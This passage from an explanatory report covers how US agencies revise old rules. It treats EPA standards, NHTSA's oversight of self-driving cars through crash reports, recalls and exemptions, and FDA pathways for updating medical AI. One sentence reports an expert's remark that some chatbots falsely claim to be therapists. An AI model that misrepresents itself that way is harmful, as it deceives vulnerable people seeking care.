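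The scientists on the committee can make it embarrassing for EPA to reject their advice, but they cannot require EPA to follow it. In 2006 EPA declined to tighten its annual limit on fine particles, although 20 of the 22 scientists on the panel had recommended doing so.

According to Blais and Wagner, these standards stayed out of the rut because they had an enforceable schedule and enough public interest to balance industry's. The record up to 2008 suggests that the schedule alone was not enough, since the same five-year duty applied to carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and sulphur oxides, and EPA had generally declined to revise those standards. Ozone and fine particles had the attention of health groups and the press. They may also have had more new evidence, which would justify the difference.

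Frequent review also has drawbacks. In March 2008, having just finished the ozone review, EPA Administrator Stephen Johnson complained about having to start again every five years and asked Congress to end the requirement, but Congress kept it. Each new standard also requires states to write new plans for meeting it. By the time the D.C. Circuit upheld the 2008 ozone standard in 2013, EPA was well into the next review.

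### The sceptics

Some scholars doubt that ossification is much of a problem. William Jordan, a law professor, looked at cases from 1985 to 1995 in which the D.C. Circuit sent a rule back to an agency as arbitrary and capricious. The agencies usually recovered within about a year and achieved their original goals. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined every federal rule that began with a published proposal between 1983 and 2006. Agencies completed an average of 560 a year and took an average of 14 to 19 months to go from proposal to final rule.

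Blais and Wagner reply that Jordan's own data show courts disrupting the most important rules. Nearly half of the returned rules were major ones, and in 80 per cent of those the ruling affected the agency's goals. An agency that spends a year repairing a rule also has less time for the next one. The Yackees acknowledge that they have no baseline for how many rules agencies should issue or how fast.

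More importantly, the Yackees measure time from when an agency publishes its proposal, but much of the work comes earlier. In a separate study of EPA's limits on toxic air pollutants, Wagner and two co-authors found that the agency took four years on average just to reach the proposal. The Yackees' count also omits rules that officials abandon as too much trouble.

This reply is sound, but it doesn't show that court review causes the delay. Blais and Wagner note that proposals fell from more than 900 in 1991 to fewer than 400 in 2005, and they accept that other factors could explain the fall. The sceptics have good evidence that agencies can still complete ordinary rules, but an average over 560 rules a year is a poor guide to the old technical standards in which Blais and Wagner expect to find ruts.

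### 462 revisions

Wagner later took part in a study that seems to contradict her earlier one. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) traced every revision since the mid-1970s in four regulatory programmes, starting from 183 original rules, and found 462 later rules that changed them. Agencies had revised 73 per cent of the originals at least once, and often several times.

| Programme | Original rules | Revised at least once |
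| --- | --- | --- |
| EPA limits on toxic air pollutants | 81 | 67 |
| EPA requirements to test chemicals | 21 | 21 |
| OSHA workplace standards | 40 | 22 |
| FCC broadcasting rules | 41 | 23 |

Much of the conflict with the 2008 study disappears when its figures are grouped by industry. Blais and Wagner counted individual limits, and a rule for one industry contained about 25 water limits on average. Grouped by industry, their figures show that EPA had changed at least one water limit in 32 of 45 industries, or 71 per cent, which is closer to the 2017 measure. An agency can therefore revise most of its rules while leaving most of the limits in them unchanged.

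The later study also counted more kinds of change. Corrections were the second largest group, and one of them changed an "of" to an "or". Other revisions gave companies more time or suspended part of a rule. Only a third of the revisions went through formal notice and comment. Agencies can skip that step when a change is minor, which helps explain how they revise rules so often despite ossification.

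Agencies have made some nontrivial rule changes without first asking for public comments. OSHA made a recommendation in its safety rules for concrete construction compulsory by changing "should" to "shall," which it called a correction. EPA exempted a class of solvent-cleaning machines from a permit requirement.

The chemical testing rules are the hardest to reconcile with the original theory. Industry was almost the only outside party involved, so Blais and Wagner's account predicts that EPA would have left the rules unchanged, but it revised every one. Most of the revisions resulted from private negotiations with the manufacturers, and about three-quarters gave companies more time. In some cases the extensions added up to five or six years. EPA often published only the words it had changed, without stating the old requirement or giving a reason.

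One-sided pressure therefore does not necessarily leave a rule in a rut. It discourages stricter limits that industry opposes, but it can still produce a steady series of small changes that suit the companies. Blais and Wagner raised this possibility when they wrote that revisions might favour industry.

### Who asked for the changes

An earlier draft of *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2016) used the agencies' published explanations to sort the revisions by who had prompted them. In most cases the agency appeared to have acted on its own. OSHA, for example, rewrote part of its concrete rules after a series of fatal accidents. Letters and petitions from interest groups were the next most common prompt. Courts prompted few revisions, but those included some of the most significant, and courts played a part in four of the six OSHA and FCC rules that the researchers studied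 closely.

These explanations probably understate outside influence, since an official who acts after a phone call from a company need not mention the call. Wagner and colleagues suspect that many cases are ambiguous for this reason, and they count regulated companies among the most important sources of pressure.

They also checked whether new presidents drive revisions, and at OSHA they found no increase in the two years after a change of administration. The one visible spike came in 1986, when a new head of the agency made toxic substances a priority.

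The pattern across programmes mostly supports Blais and Wagner's emphasis on who takes part. At OSHA, unions and employers both watch the rules closely. The agency revised only a little over half of its original rules, but its revisions were the most substantial of the four programmes. One rule accumulated 189 changes over 361 published pages. OSHA also usually explained its changes clearly, as did the FCC, which often heard from groups that disagreed. The study covered only four programmes, so differences in subject matter could account for some of the pattern.

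### Planning the next revision in advance

To reduce ossification, many scholars have proposed that courts defer more to agencies. Blais and Wagner reject this as a remedy for ruts, because it would weaken judicial review as a safeguard on every rule, and industry would dominate revisions just as much. They instead propose changes that would favour revision directly.

Their main proposal is to write future revisions into the original rule, while the public is still paying attention. EPA might limit an ironworks to 0.05 millilitres of cyanide an hour at first, lower that to 0.035 some years later, and continue the schedule for 20 or 25 years. Each stricter limit would take effect automatically unless companies showed that they could not meet or afford it. EPA phased lead out of petrol in a similar way. An agency could adopt the idea without waiting for Congress.

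A schedule of future limits would give equipment makers a reason to invest. But it would make the first rule longer and easier to attack, and officials would have to predict how a technology will develop, which is often what they know least about. The schedule would also last only as long as the rule that contains it. When EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in 2026, it also eliminated the limits it had already set for future model years.

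Another proposal would let anyone petition for a stricter limit by showing that better equipment was available at a reasonable cost. The agency could refuse only after taking comments and explaining its reasons, and courts would review a refusal more sceptically than a decision to grant the petition. The advantage is that this would divide the industry, because companies that already used or sold cleaner equipment would have a reason to demand rules that their competitors would struggle to meet. The proposal would probably need new legislation.

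Blais and Wagner would copy the process used for air quality standards, with its regular reviews and outside panel of scientists, but only for the few most important science-based standards because of the expense.

Congress has not adopted any of these as a general procedure, and the reviews that did become common have a different purpose. Every president from Jimmy Carter to Barack Obama ordered agencies to re-examine existing rules, largely at the urging of regulated industries, and a 1980 law requires a review within ten years of rules that heavily burden small businesses. Wagner and colleagues could trace fewer than 1 per cent of the revisions they studied to such requirements. Since companies already obtain many adjustments informally, Wagner and colleagues suggest that agencies use these reviews to re-examine rules they have changed significantly without the public noticing.

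## Self-driving cars: gathering evidence before writing rules

After losing the airbag case in 1983, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) turned from writing standards to recalls, and it has taken a similar approach to self-driving cars. In 2015 Google asked the agency how its rules applied to a car without a steering wheel. By late 2026 NHTSA still had no standard for how well such a car must drive. In the meantime it had collected crash reports, granted exemptions and pressed companies to repair their software.

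### A law written for human drivers

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 lets NHTSA set safety standards for new vehicles. Each standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, which in practice means a test that anyone can repeat with the same result, such as measuring how far a car travels before it stops. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet every standard and can sell them without NHTSA's approval. The agency tests some cars afterwards. Manufacturers must also recall and repair any car with a safety defect, even if it meets all the standards.

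An objective test of driving is much harder to write than a test of brakes. Wansley (2024) points out in *Regulating Driving Automation Safety* that a standard can only test technology in a controlled setting, but what matters about driving software is how it handles strange situations on real roads.

The existing standards were also written for cars with human drivers. NHTSA's regulations define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". Google wanted to leave the steering wheel and pedals out of its self-driving car because it feared passengers would override the software and cause crashes. It suggested that NHTSA could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for such a car, treat the software as the driver, or treat whoever sat in the front left seat as if they were in the driver's position.

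In its reply, NHTSA (2016) accepted the second suggestion, defining the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". But this solved only some of Google's problems. The brake standard requires a foot control. NHTSA noted that the software had no feet, but it could not remove this explicit requirement by reinterpreting the word "driver". Other standards require controls that the driver can operate and warning lights that the driver can see. NHTSA agreed that the software could count as the driver under these standards too, but it had no test for whether a computer can "see" a warning light, so it could not verify that the car complied.

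NHTSA told Google that these problems required new rules and invited it to apply for exemptions in the meantime. The agency conceded that rulemaking could be too slow as a first response to fast-changing technology.

Most of these obstacles concern the car's hardware. A company can avoid them by adding self-driving software to an ordinary car with a wheel and pedals, as Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, did with its first large fleet. The standards therefore delayed cars without pedals but included no test of whether the software in any car drove safely.

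### Why agencies wait, and what waiting costs

Matthew Wansley's *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) offers a general theory of why agencies fail to regulate new technologies in time. He argues that an agency needs information to get a rule through public comments, cost-benefit analysis and court review. When a technology has barely reached the market, officials can only speculate at each of these steps, and companies can raise many objections that officials lack the facts to rebut.

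Officials therefore tend to wait, and the politics change in the meantime. A new industry may consist of start-ups with no lobbyists or trade association, but a few years later it may have both, along with thousands of employees who would oppose a ban. The public may also grow attached to the product. Wansley imagines that mobile phones turned out to cause cancer. The government could probably have restricted them in 1990, when about 5 million Americans had mobile subscriptions, but would find it much harder now even if no phone company lobbied.

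Wansley concludes that by the time an agency can justify a strict rule, the industry may be too entrenched to accept one. He is more comfortable with agencies acting early to keep companies from becoming entrenched than to keep the public from coming to like something, since a majority may be entitled to its preferences. He admits that he cannot prove the theory in the abstract and relies on examples.

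In 2009 the FDA blocked a shipment of e-cigarettes as an unapproved drug product, but the D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency could not treat e-cigarettes as drugs when the seller made no medical claims for them. The FDA did not propose to regulate them as tobacco products until April 2014, when it wrote that it still lacked the data to say how they affected public health. Meanwhile, the share of high school students who had used one in the past month rose from 1.5 per cent in 2011 to 13.4 per cent in 2014. Small independent firms had dominated the market, but the big tobacco companies began buying them in 2012.

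Wansley doubted that e-cigarette rules stricter than the FDA's proposal were still politically possible. The FDA finalised its rule in 2016. Adler (2017), in *Regulatory Obstacles to Harm-Reduction*, objected that regulating e-cigarettes like tobacco would discourage a product that could help smokers quit. Although the industry had grown large, the FDA later refused many flavoured liquids and largely won in the Supreme Court, helped by a law that put the burden of proof on companies. By then, e-cigarettes had spread among teenagers.

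Wansley proposes a statute that would give agencies temporary power to organise experiments with a risky new technology and to ban or limit it everywhere else until the experiments ended. The agency would then have to write a rule or lift the restriction. He would not use this approach for catastrophic risks, where experiments may be unethical, or for harms that take decades to appear.

Wansley thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law, so he suggested that agencies try interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. Courts allow these only for good cause, such as an emergency, and he doubted that a judge would accept an industry's growing political power as good cause.

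He was less certain about self-driving cars and called his evidence on them only "suggestive". There was no single factual question for an experiment to answer. He worried mostly about what he called reverse entrenchment, in which one careless company causes a notorious crash and the public turns against a technology that could save thousands of lives. He therefore suggested controlling road tests, and perhaps banning tests of cars that rely on a person to take over in an emergency. Google had stopped testing such cars because its engineers concluded that a passenger might be reading or asleep.

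### Crash reports without a rule

NHTSA was already moving away from rules. Mashaw and Harfst (2017) describe its emerging model of "cooperative regulation", which relied on guidance and voluntary agreements that the industry accepted without suing.

In 2021 NHTSA acted more forcefully, ordering named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) bases this requirement on the agency's statutory power to demand information. NHTSA did not have to predict costs and benefits or prove that the cars were dangerous, so it avoided most of the hurdles in Wansley's first step.

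NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers crashes in which an automated system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. It distinguishes automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving under set conditions, as in a robotaxi, from Level 2 systems, which control steering and speed while a person watches the road. For both, companies must report any crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian is hit. For automated driving systems, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle needed towing or property damage exceeded a threshold.

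NHTSA has amended the order several times. The 2023 version gave companies five days to report less serious crashes, according to Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. NHTSA relaxed the order again from June 2025, though some observers had expected a repeal after the change of president that year, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies now have five days to report the worst crashes, instead of the original one, and report the others monthly.

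The order is still not a permanent rule. In 2025 NHTSA announced a proposal to write it into regulation that November, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. In 2026 the agency was asking the White House budget office to reinstate approval of the reporting for another three years. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported continued mandatory reporting.

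The order gets information to NHTSA quickly. On 23 January 2026, an unsupervised Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed its formal report five days later. NHTSA (2026) recorded minor injuries and opened an investigation.

### What the crash data can show

The crash reports that companies file with NHTSA can help identify problems worth investigating, but they are poor for ranking companies or measuring safety. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its data alone. Some companies' cars transmit data that alerts them to a crash almost at once, while other companies may hear of one only if the owner complains. A company with better equipment can therefore report more crashes and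 look more dangerous. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their written account of a crash confidential.

Tesla's robotaxi figures are easy to misread. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article produced with AI, counted 43 reports from Tesla's robotaxi service in the automated-driving file in November, up from 22 in July. The median speed before the crash was 1 mile per hour. Tesla had reported 3.11 million driverless miles from January to mid-October, with no injuries. Dividing 43 by 3.11 million would give the wrong crash rate, because the crash reports include trips with a safety monitor on board and Tesla's mileage leaves them out.

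The most prominent comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, which told CBS News in December 2025 that its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes and a twelfth as many involving injured pedestrians (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Its software had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA (2025).

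Waymo's first 100 million miles are enough to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers, but not its death rate. More than 40,000 people die on American roads each year and over two million are injured, in roughly three trillion miles of driving. That is a little over one death and about 65 injuries per 100 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver could easily have no deaths, or two, by chance, but a fivefold difference in injuries would be hard to explain that way.

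Waymo's claimed safety advantage over human drivers could still reflect an unfair comparison. The national figures include rural highways, drunk drivers and old cars, while Waymo has operated mainly in a few cities. But people do not report many minor collisions to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo says it uses comparable human benchmarks. Its claimed advantage is large enough that only a serious flaw in the benchmark would erase it, but outsiders need the company's own mileage data to check. A good average can also hide a specific danger, as Waymo's record around school buses showed.

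### The school bus recall

Every state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In Atlanta in 2025, a Waymo car stopped for such a bus, then steered around its front and past the stop arm, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

By 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding and leaving buses. Waymo refused. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it would pause, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November, but the district said a 20th citation came after that date.

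Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect, in which cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received the new software. In an ordinary recall, owners take their cars to a dealer, and some never do. Waymo owned every car, so the filing mainly put the defect and the promised remedy on the public record.

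The violations continued. A separate investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend safety changes but cannot order them, covered two incidents in Austin in January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had occurred after the company said it had finished the fix (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo replied that it had improved the software further and had received no citations since March.

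The recall was quick compared with rulemaking. It came less than eight weeks after the investigation began, and NHTSA did not need a rule about school buses because it could treat the behaviour as a defect. But the agency took eleven more months to open a formal inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and the cars kept carrying passengers throughout. It is also unclear what would count as fixed, because human drivers pass stopped buses too and NHTSA has never set a standard for how often a robotaxi may do so.

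Something similar happened with freeway construction zones. Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November 2026, after more such incidents, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the company then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed another recall on 19 November, before it had a remedy. Waymo filed a separate recall the same day over how its cars respond to police directing traffic.

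In a 2024 article, Wansley argues that crash reports and recalls could become an effective system of regulation. He would extend crash reporting to all vehicles and require new ones to transmit safety data and accept software updates. He would also have NHTSA use recalls to restrict where an unsafe system may operate until its developer has safer code. In the freeway case, a state regulator imposed the restriction through its power over permits.

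### Exemptions and the changes of 2025 and 2026

A company that wants to sell a car without pedals can apply for an exemption by showing that the car is as safe as the standards require. The law caps each exemption at 2,500 vehicles a year. In July 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox, which Amazon owns, the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, windscreen wipers and rear visibility, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). NHTSA kept the power to issue operating authorisations that can expand as the technology matures. Zoox still needs permission from the states.

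Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) raised the concern that, under the two-year exemption, rules developed around one company's technology could favour that company. However, the exemption lets NHTSA set conditions in advance, which it cannot do for Waymo's ordinary cars.

In 2026 NHTSA also began to rewrite the standards that had caused problems for Google. Its brake proposal would require a pedal only in cars that people can drive, and would keep the same stopping distances for all cars (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) covers the lighting proposal.

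| Date | What NHTSA did | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Relaxed the crash-reporting order | In effect |
| June 2026 | Proposed dropping brake pedals for cars without manual controls | Proposal |
| June 2026 | Abandoned a planned voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles | Withdrawn |
| July 2026 | Exempted Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight standards | Granted with conditions |
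| July 2026 | Let cars built before an exemption qualify for it | Interim final rule |
| October 2026 | Proposed dropping some manual lighting controls for automated vehicles | Proposal |

Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab on 3 September 2026, without waiting for the brake rule. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, but Tesla certified that it met every standard. NHTSA opened an audit on the day service began. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), officials will examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. That approach resembles Google's first suggestion in 2015. In a 2016 letter limited to Google's design, NHTSA wrote that a car without a foot brake would not comply with the brake standard as written.

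### How far events bear Wansley out

Wansley was right that NHTSA would wait. By March 2026 it had finalised only one rule on automated vehicle technologies (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A lack of information does not fully explain the delay. The agency identified the brake-pedal problem in February 2016 and took more than ten years to propose a solution, although it did not need to know how safely the software drove to see that a computer does not need a pedal. NHTSA could still issue easy rules quickly. On 3 June 2026 it published 14 rules to remove obsolete text from its regulations (Covington, 2026).

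Contrary to Wansley's theory, the agency did not wait passively. Its crash-reporting order produced evidence that no voluntary programme would have, and it used recalls to act on that evidence. Neither required the new statute he wanted.

His fear of reverse entrenchment has some support. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. But the damage was mostly limited to Cruise, and Waymo kept expanding.

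It is harder to say whether the industry is now entrenched. Google had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles when Wansley wrote, and Waymo now covers more than that in a week, yet California could still bar Waymo from freeways. The industry has reason to want federal rules, because the old standards forbid some of its designs. Most of the recent changes remove those obstacles, much as companies in a rulemaking rut win the revisions that suit them. The administration's preference for deregulation may explain these changes as much as the industry's power does.

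The last step of Wansley's argument, in which the industry blocks a strict rule, is untested because NHTSA has not yet proposed one. In July 2026 the agency was developing requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first performance standards. On that schedule, the data will not be complete until about 2029, when the companies that would have to meet a demanding standard will probably be much larger.

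## Medical software that changes after approval: authorising updates in advance

Waymo can send new driving software to its whole fleet without NHTSA's permission, because car makers certify their own vehicles. Companies that make medical software often need the FDA's permission to sell a product and again to change it. That system works tolerably well for a hip implant, which stays the same for years, but badly for software that developers keep improving, especially AI that they retrain on new data.

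### The 1976 device law

Congress set up the system in 1976 by amending the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It divided devices into three classes by the controls needed to make them reasonably safe and effective. Class I devices, such as bandages, must meet only general requirements. Class II devices must also meet "special controls" for their type, such as particular tests or warnings. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, and their makers must usually run clinical trials to get it.

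Most devices that the FDA reviews take an easier route called 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Act. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If a device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a new category with its own controls. Later devices can use that device as their predicate.

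The maker of a cleared device must seek a new clearance from the FDA before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device. This includes improvements, so a company may need a new clearance because retraining made its model more accurate. Review takes months, while software developers may want to release an update every few weeks.

Companies generally lock their models once a regulator has authorised them, according to *AEGIS*, an article that proposes a system for monitoring medical AI. But a locked model can still get worse, a problem engineers call drift. A hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating different patients, and the model then has to read images unlike those it learned from.

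### Vetting the developer

In July 2017 the FDA began piloting a different approach called Pre-Cert, short for precertification. The agency would assess whether a company developed software well and monitored it after sale. A company that passed could expect a shorter review of each product, or perhaps none.

The FDA chose nine companies, including Apple and Fitbit, from more than 100 applicants, according to Applied Clinical Trials. It stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more companies for the same information.

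The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes how officials visited the companies or met them remotely. They collected about 250 measures that software teams use to track their own work, such as complaints, defects and how often a team had to withdraw an update. They then tested, without affecting any real decisions, whether an appraisal of the company could replace some of the paperwork in an application. In one test, staff went back to products the FDA had already reviewed. They could use either a bare statement that the company had passed or a detailed report, but a short summary raised more questions than it answered. In another test, volunteers sent new products through normal De Novo review while the FDA put together a "mock" application on the Pre-Cert model for comparison.

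The statute limited the pilot in several ways. The FDA could formally use the new approach only for De Novo applications, so it had few products to work with. Any special controls it set for a pilot product would also have applied to every later device that used the product as its predicate, even if the later device's maker had never joined the pilot. The FDA also could not make participating companies provide more information than the law already required. They volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.

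In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot, concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing powers, and asked for new legislation. While the pilot was still running, Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* had reported that at least one industry group thought the agency should get approval from Congress first.

The FDA's report mostly blames the statute, but some of the problems it describes would have arisen under any law. Officials had not fixed their criteria in advance, so the early appraisals were too vague to support regulatory decisions. They could not yet identify low-risk products for which vetting the company would be enough. For moderate-risk products in general, they found that vetting the company could not replace a review of the product's clinical performance and cybersecurity.

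The savings would also have gone mainly to companies with many products. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) describes a study of the FDA's public list of AI devices up to December 2025, in which 502 of 740 companies had only one device. Still, Silverman, who used to run device compliance at the FDA, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves a second look and more help from Congress.

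### Approving a change before making it

Three months after the pilot ended, Congress adopted a narrower idea that the FDA had raised in a 2019 discussion paper. Section 515C of the Act, which became law on 29 December 2022, lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make and the tests each one must pass. A change that follows the plan needs no new review, even if it would otherwise have required one.

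The section covers every kind of device, and plans are optional. The FDA issued draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023, finalised it in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan with three parts. One of its hypothetical examples is software that reads chest X-rays and flags those that may show a misplaced feeding tube, so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. The maker tested the software on certain X-ray machines and now wants to improve it and extend it to other machines. The table shows how a plan for this software might look.

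| Part of the plan | What the maker sets out | For the feeding-tube software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it must reach | Catch a higher, stated share of misplaced tubes, and work on additional X-ray machines |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining, tests, pass marks and steps for releasing the update | Retrain on new images, then show that accuracy on the new machines is statistically equivalent to accuracy on the old ones |
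| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control the risks | The software might miss tubes in images from an unfamiliar machine, so the maker tests each machine before release |

If the retrained software passes, the maker records the results, updates the labelling, tells users and releases the update. If the maker uses the same images to teach the software to spot a collapsed lung, it needs a new submission, even if the software does this just as accurately, because the plan did not mention that change. The maker would probably also need a new submission for a planned change if it could not follow the test method it had promised. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the product or go to court.

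The changes must also keep the device within its original intended use. The FDA recommends that a plan list only a few specific changes that the maker can test. It is willing to consider plans under which software updates itself, or changes differently at each hospital, but it wants makers to set clear limits on such updates.

The law also limits how far devices can drift through a series of unreviewed changes. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

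A plan resembles Blais and Wagner's proposal to write future revisions into a rule from the start, but the incentives are better because the company wants the revision. However, if the company never makes a planned improvement, the FDA does not count that as a departure from the plan. A plan therefore removes an obstacle to fixing a model that has drifted, but does not by itself oblige anyone to fix it. Congress did allow the FDA to require a company to report when a device does not work as intended under its plan.

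### A plan in use

Fibresolve, made by the American company Imvaria, reads lung scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease that is hard to distinguish from about 200 others. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe the update that followed. Some of them work for Imvaria.

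The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the original neural network with one of a newer type. The plan required the new version to meet the original targets of catching more than 30 per cent of patients with the disease and correctly excluding more than 80 per cent of those without it. The company also had to rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more on either measure.

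| Result on the same 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caught, of 83 with the disease | 34 | 37 |
| Correctly excluded, of 217 without it | 188 | 191 |

Version 2 passed, although its gains are small enough to be due to chance. The safety margin was generous, since a ten-point drop would have made the software miss about a quarter of the cases it catches. Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison more precise, but their scans had also supported the original authorisation. A company that tests successive updates on one set of patients may pick versions that happen to suit those patients.

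In this example, the plan covers adding a second neural network and three new inputs, changes that would probably have required a new submission under the old system.

### How strong the original evidence is

The FDA has authorised change plans through all three review routes, according to Healthcare Dive. The number of devices that could use them is growing fast. The study that GigHz describes counted 1,430 authorisations of AI devices by the end of 2025, including 331 that year, and about three-quarters were in radiology.

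An update plan compares each new version with the original, so weak evidence for the original weakens the case for every update. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined the public documents for every AI device on the FDA's list up to August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for only a little over half of the devices, and stated for about a quarter that the maker had not done one. Very few of the studies were randomised. The evidence may be somewhat better than this, because public summaries can leave out some of what the FDA saw, but a hospital deciding whether to trust an updated model has only the public documents.

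### Laboratory tests are not devices

Congress gave the FDA its power to authorise change plans. In the same years, the agency tried to extend the 1976 law to laboratory tests without new legislation, but lost in court.

Many hospital and commercial laboratories design their own tests and run them in-house, for example to look for mutations in a tumour. The FDA had long maintained that these tests were devices but had mostly chosen not to enforce device rules against them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end that leniency over four years. The title of JD Supra's *FDA promotes pre-approval for changes to devices, LDTs via PCCPs* indicates that the agency was also ready to offer change plans (PCCPs) for these laboratory-developed tests (LDTs).

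Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the whole rule in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. The Act defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or "other similar or related article". Interpreting those words independently, as *Loper Bright* requires, Judge Sean Jordan concluded that they refer to physical products and that a laboratory test is a professional service that trained staff perform. Congress had also passed a separate law in 1988 to regulate laboratories. The FDA did not appeal, and it withdrew the rule that September.

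Software is not a physical product either, but its legal status as a device is more secure. Congress has amended the definition of a device to exclude certain software functions, which would be pointless if software could never be a device. Products that do a professional's work may be harder cases. A company whose chatbot conducts therapy sessions could argue that it provides a service, not an article.

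### Generative AI

A change plan works only if the maker can describe a change in advance and test it. Generative AI, which produces text or images, makes both difficult. Users can ask a chatbot anything, and it may answer the same question differently each time. Many medical products also rely on a general model from another company, which may change it or reveal little about how it works. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that the guidance on change plans does not give blanket permission to replace a model.

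The FDA's committee of outside advisers on digital health discussed generative AI at its first meeting, in 2024. The members did not vote on recommendations, but they organised their advice around testing before sale, managing risk and monitoring after sale. At a 2025 committee meeting on mental health devices, experts worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support, and one said that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

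By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. It had given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review, to a few generative products, including two that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. It had also admitted generative products to a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice.

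On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions. It proposes to judge risk by how much a product does on its own, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how badly a wrong output could hurt someone.

The paper mainly proposes evaluating generative products somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors, because nobody can test every possible input. A product would first undergo standard tests of its medical knowledge and safety. The maker would then confirm that it works with patients. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including running the product on old patient records, running it alongside clinicians without affecting care, and, where the risk justifies it, conducting a full trial. Companies that build general models could also choose to give the FDA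 confidential information about them to use in reviewing products built on those models.

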